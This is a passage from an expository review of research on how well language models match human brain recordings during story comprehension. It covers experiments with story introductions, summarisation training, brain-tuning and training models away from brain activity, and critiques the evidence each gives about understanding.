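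The study also cannot show how brain scores relate to understanding this story, because He and colleagues included only children who had answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Results on separate tests of discourse comprehension and story retelling were not significantly related to brain scores.

### One story with two introductions

Attention is less of a problem if researchers change what listeners believe about a story. In an experiment Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues published in 2017, forty people heard a shortened, eleven-and-a-half-minute version of J. D. Salinger's "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes". In the story, Arthur phones his friend Lee late at night because he can't find his wife, Joanie. Lee has a woman beside him, and the story leaves open who she is. The researchers told half the listeners beforehand that she was Joanie and that she and Lee were having an affair.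 They told the other half that Arthur was paranoid and his suspicions were unfounded.

Everyone heard the same recording, so consistent differences between the groups' brain responses must come from the introduction rather than from the sounds, words or pace. The introduction could have affected these responses through emotion or attention to particular characters, as well as through interpretation. Both groups could understand the story and still disagree about who was in the room.

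*Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension* (Chen, Zada and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the recordings of 38 of these listeners with a hidden Markov model. This method treats the brain as being in one of a few states at each moment and estimates from the recordings what the states are and when they occur. The two most common kinds of state appeared in both groups and involved auditory, language and default mode regions. Two others involved networks for attention and control, and Chen and colleagues associate one with the affair introduction and the other with the paranoia introduction.

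The differences between the groups were modest. The most common state took up 62% of the time in the affair group and 54% in the paranoia group. For three of the four states, the difference between the groups was larger than in at least 95% of random divisions of the listeners. Two of those three states made up a single two-state model, so their results are not independent, since less time in one meant more time in the other. The association of states with particular groups is also doubtful. The state that Chen and colleagues link to the affair introduction took up more of the paranoia group's time (46%) than of the affair group's (38%).

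They conclude that the introduction slightly biases which networks listeners engage and leaves most of the processing unchanged. That seems a fair reading, and it weakens the case for using brain scores to measure story understanding. If listeners with opposite beliefs about the central fact of a story have mostly similar brain activity, a model can get a high brain score whichever belief it encodes, and even if it encodes neither.

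The groups differed much more clearly in their behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked 122 other people to press a key whenever they heard evidence for the interpretation in their introduction. Arthur's speech raised the odds of a key press about eightfold in the paranoia group and had little effect in the affair group. The difference arose partly because the instructions told the groups to look for different things.

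A language model could also receive one introduction or the other. Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective changes in human listeners are aligned with the contextual transformation*, treated a listener's perspective as changing the representations of words. They fine-tuned a model to produce two versions of its representations, one for each group of Yeshurun's listeners, and each version fitted its own group's brain responses better. This is a much more specific test than an ordinary brain score, because information about the sounds or the general topic helps equally with both groups.

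The evidence would be stronger with a test of the models' answers. Fine-tuning could change how a model represents "wife" or "jealous" without affecting whether it would say that Joanie was in Lee's flat. If each version of the model also gave the answers of the group it was tuned for, the brain and behavioural matches would support each other.

In *Narrative "twist" shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features*, Sava-Segal, Grall and Finn (2026) changed how each participant interpreted a story. Participants listened twice to a story with a plot twist in the middle. The second time, they knew about the twist from the beginning, and their brains represented features of the story differently. This design avoids comparing different people's brains, but the story is also more familiar the second time, so the design needs a control for repetition alone. It would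 suit detective stories well. Researchers could give a model the early chapters with and without the solution, then check whether its representations change in the same scenes as the listeners' brain responses.

### Training models to summarise books

Researchers can also change the model and keep the readers the same. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training Language Models to Summarize Narratives Improves Brain Alignment*, compared each of four language models with a version trained on BookSum, a collection of book chapters and human-written summaries. The chapters average more than 5,000 words and the summaries about 500. Summarizing a chapter requires a model to select what matters, so the researchers expected this training to improve its understanding of stories.

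They measured brain alignment using fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, which BookSum doesn't include. They held out each quarter of the chapter in turn and removed the scans next to the boundaries. They also compressed every model's representation of a word to ten numbers, so a model couldn't score higher just because its representations were longer.

For one of their measures, 20v20 accuracy, the regression predicts 20 consecutive scans, or 40 seconds of reading. The researchers then check whether the prediction fits the scans from the right stretch of text better than scans from a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

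All four models matched the readers' brains significantly better after learning to summarise. Their ability to predict missing words in the same *Harry Potter* chapter didn't change in the same way:

| Model | Longest input, in tokens | Brain alignment after training | Word prediction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1,024 | better | no significant change |
| LED | 16,384 | better | worse |
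| BigBird | 4,096 | better | worse |
| LongT5 | 16,384 | better | better |

Better word prediction therefore can't explain the gain in at least three of the models. Training a model to summarise just any text is not enough either, since a version of BART trained to summarise news articles was not substantially better than the original. Aw and Toneva also compared the summarising models with models trained only to predict words in the BookSum texts, to check that the gain didn't come from training on more fiction.

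The improvement appeared when models received at least 20 words of context, but not with one to five words. Brain alignment was highest with about 500 words of context, both before and after the training. That is roughly ten times the best length for older models, but only a tenth of the chapter.

Aw and Toneva then separately analyzed scans in which the text mentioned characters, emotions or physical motions, using 160 scans for each so that differences in frequency wouldn't affect the comparison. Summary training improved the match for all three, and most for characters in most models. They show the sizes of these gains only in graphs. They describe the correlations as low, partly because their averages include many voxels that have little to do with language. In some voxels, the match got worse.

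The researchers take the result for characters as a sign that the models had learned important elements of narrative, but a simpler explanation is possible. The labels for characters mark words such as "Draco", and summaries of novels are full of names, so a model trained to write summaries may learn to represent names more distinctly. That would help predict a reader's response to a name even if the model contained no more information about what Draco wants.

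In this experiment, training on summaries fairly clearly caused the rise in brain alignment. But nobody tested whether the trained models understood the *Harry Potter* chapter any better. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Training language models for deeper understanding improves brain alignment*, which claimed more than the experiment could show. Researchers could test understanding by asking the models questions about the chapter. They could also train other models on chapters paired with the wrong summaries. If that raised brain alignment just as much, the gain would come from the style and vocabulary of summaries.

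### Judging the next sentence and following instructions

Yu, Gu and colleagues made a much smaller change to a model's training. They trained two versions of BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia. Both learned to fill in missing words, and one also learned next-sentence prediction, which means judging whether the second of two pieces of text really followed the first. To do this well, the model has to represent how sentences fit together.

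The researchers used representational similarity analysis and found that the extra task raised alignment for the Mars text in four of ten language regions, three of them in the right hemisphere. The task made no significant difference to alignment in the multiple demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task.

The researchers repeated the comparison with recordings of nine people reading 384 mostly unconnected sentences, and the pattern reversed. Alignment rose in five of the 20 multiple demand regions and in none of the language regions. They suggest that the brain uses different networks to connect coherent and incoherent sentences. This is plausible, but the two sets of recordings also came from different people in different experiments.

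The main missing control is repeated training, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Even models trained in exactly the same way differ somewhat, since they start from different random weights, so the researchers would need several of each kind to show that next-sentence prediction produced the difference. Like Aw and Toneva's experiment, this one would then show that the training task changed brain alignment, without measuring whether understanding changed.

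The evidence on instruction tuning is less favourable. The 6.2% gain that Aw, Montariol and colleagues reported in 2023 came from an analysis that used shuffled splits. *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (Changjiang Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models matched readers' eye movements and brain activity better, but that instruction tuning did not improve the match. Instruction tuning makes a model much more useful for answering questions about a text, so behaviour seems to improve a good deal here while brain alignment stays about the same.

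### Training a model on brain recordings

In all these experiments, researchers change the training and then measure brain alignment. Brain-tuning makes brain alignment the goal of the training. Researchers adjust only the regression when they fit an ordinary encoding model, but in brain-tuning they adjust the language model too.

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, give a version of the procedure for text:

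1. Feed the model the words that a person read during five consecutive scans, or ten seconds.
2. Use an added layer, the brain head, to predict the person's recordings from the model's representations.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity in each voxel.
4. Adjust the brain head and the model to raise the correlations, while also training the model to keep predicting words well.

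The training minimises a single number, the loss:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{words}} + 10\,L_{\text{brain}}, \qquad L_{\text{brain}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} r_v$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct words a low probability, $r_v$ is the correlation for voxel $v$, and $V$ is the number of voxels. With these weights, raising the average correlation by 0.01 reduces the loss as much as lowering $L_{\text{words}}$ by 1.

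As early as 2019, researchers had trained BERT to predict brain recordings. The training improved its predictions of new recordings, but Aw and Toneva point out that nobody knew what the model had learned from it. The more informative results came from speech models, which process sound instead of text. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* (2025), Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models then matched new recordings better in brain regions that respond to meaning, and the match depended less on simple features of the sound. They also did better on tasks that require some grasp of what a speaker means.

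Merlin and Toneva describe this as the first substantial practical benefit of improving a speech model's brain alignment. Training on brain recordings improved the model's abilities, which is the causal direction BrainAlign relies on. But speech models had more to gain than text models do, because they started with relatively poor information about meaning. Other training targets may also work as well as brain recordings. To find out, researchers need to compare brain-tuning with training the same speech model to predict a text model's representations of the same stories, which would cost far less than scanning people.

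### Training a model away from the brain

If brain alignment helps a model process language, removing it should make the model worse at that. Merlin and Toneva tested this by making BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B worse at predicting brain activity. They used two sets of fMRI recordings, one from the eight readers of *Harry Potter* and one from six people reading eleven stories from *The Moth*.

The procedure resembles brain-tuning with one step reversed. The brain head still learns to predict the recordings, but the training changes the model to make those predictions worse. This tends to remove whatever information in the representations helps the head. Meanwhile, the model is still trained to predict words. The aim is a correlation of zero, and the brain part of the loss uses squared correlations here, presumably because a correlation of −0.3 would reveal as much about the brain as one of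 0.3.

For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" models in the same way but with the scans in random order. These models had the same number of training steps on the same text but should have kept any information about the brain. The researchers compared a misaligned model with its brain-preserving counterpart only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, the models for six of the eight readers met these conditions.

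They then gave the models more than 200 language tests from a benchmark called Holmes. In these tests, researchers train a small classifier on the model's representations and check whether the classifier can tell, for example, what part of speech a word is or whether "the cucumber were hurled" is grammatical. The tests cover word forms (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), meaning (semantics), reasoning, and relations between sentences (discourse).

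The misaligned models did worse overall, but the result varied between models and recordings:

| Model and recordings | Where the misaligned model did significantly worse |
|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | all five areas |
| BERT, *The Moth* | syntax and semantics |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | syntax and semantics |
| Llama, *The Moth* | syntax and morphology |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | overall difference just short of significance (p = 0.055) |
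| GPT-2, *The Moth* | no consistent difference |

When Merlin and Toneva averaged the results over all six combinations, no single area showed a significant difference. Also, their main measure is a win rate, which counts how often one model is significantly better on a test. A model could lose many tests by a small margin, so the win rate doesn't measure how much ability the misaligned models lost.

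This is the best causal evidence that brain alignment matters for language, since the researchers deliberately changed it and linguistic abilities fell. Their conclusion that a model needs brain alignment to keep its linguistic competence is too strong, because the comparison doesn't show what kind of information was responsible for the drop.

The brain responds to the meanings of words, so removing everything that predicts brain activity will also remove some information about meaning. A classifier that needs this information will then do worse. We would expect the same result if researchers used a dictionary instead of brain scans to decide what to remove. Scans in random order don't control for this because they have no reliable relationship to the text, so training a model to remove what predicts them removes very little.

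A better control would remove the information in the model's representations that predicts some other target equally well. For example, researchers could remove the information that predicts the 65 word-meaning scores from Kolling and Toneva's study. If that did as much damage as removing the brain information, the brain information would have no special role. They could also remove only the information that predicts auditory cortex, to see how much of the harm comes from things like word length.

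Merlin and Toneva compared the models' word prediction only on held-out parts of the texts people had read in the scanner, so the misaligned models may have become worse at predicting other kinds of text. They found no significant difference on the held-out parts, but there could still be a real one.

Merlin and Toneva also brain-tuned the same models, and the tuned versions beat the brain-preserving ones in every combination. The original models are a fairer comparison, because the brain-preserving models had gone through the reversed training with scrambled scans, which may have harmed them a little. The brain-tuned versions were ahead of the originals in most combinations but behind in some. BERT improved significantly after tuning on *The Moth* but not after tuning on *Harry Potter*.

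### No brain-tuned model tested on a book

Nobody appears to have tested a brain-tuned model's comprehension of a whole book. The closest tests in Merlin and Toneva's study cover sentence order and which earlier phrase a word refers to, and a model can pass them without following a story. BERT accepts only 512 tokens and GPT-2 only 1,024, too few for a book-length test. Llama 3.2 1B accepts about 128,000, enough for *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, but such a small model would probably do badly on questions about a novel with or without brain-tuning.

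The experiment would be worth running on a larger model. Researchers could brain-tune one copy, tune a second on the same recordings in random order, and train a third only on the text of the stories. They could then test all three and the original model on NoCha's pairs of true and false claims about recent novels. With 1,001 pairs, the margin of error for each model would be about three percentage points, so the test could detect a moderate gain but not a small one.

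Training a model to predict brain responses may not improve its understanding of full narratives. Each training example in Merlin and Toneva's procedure covers ten seconds of reading, and the model is trained to predict the brain's response to those few words. It can get better at this without learning to remember a clue from an earlier chapter. To teach that, researchers would need to give the model the earlier chapters and use recordings in which the reader's response to a late scene depends on them.
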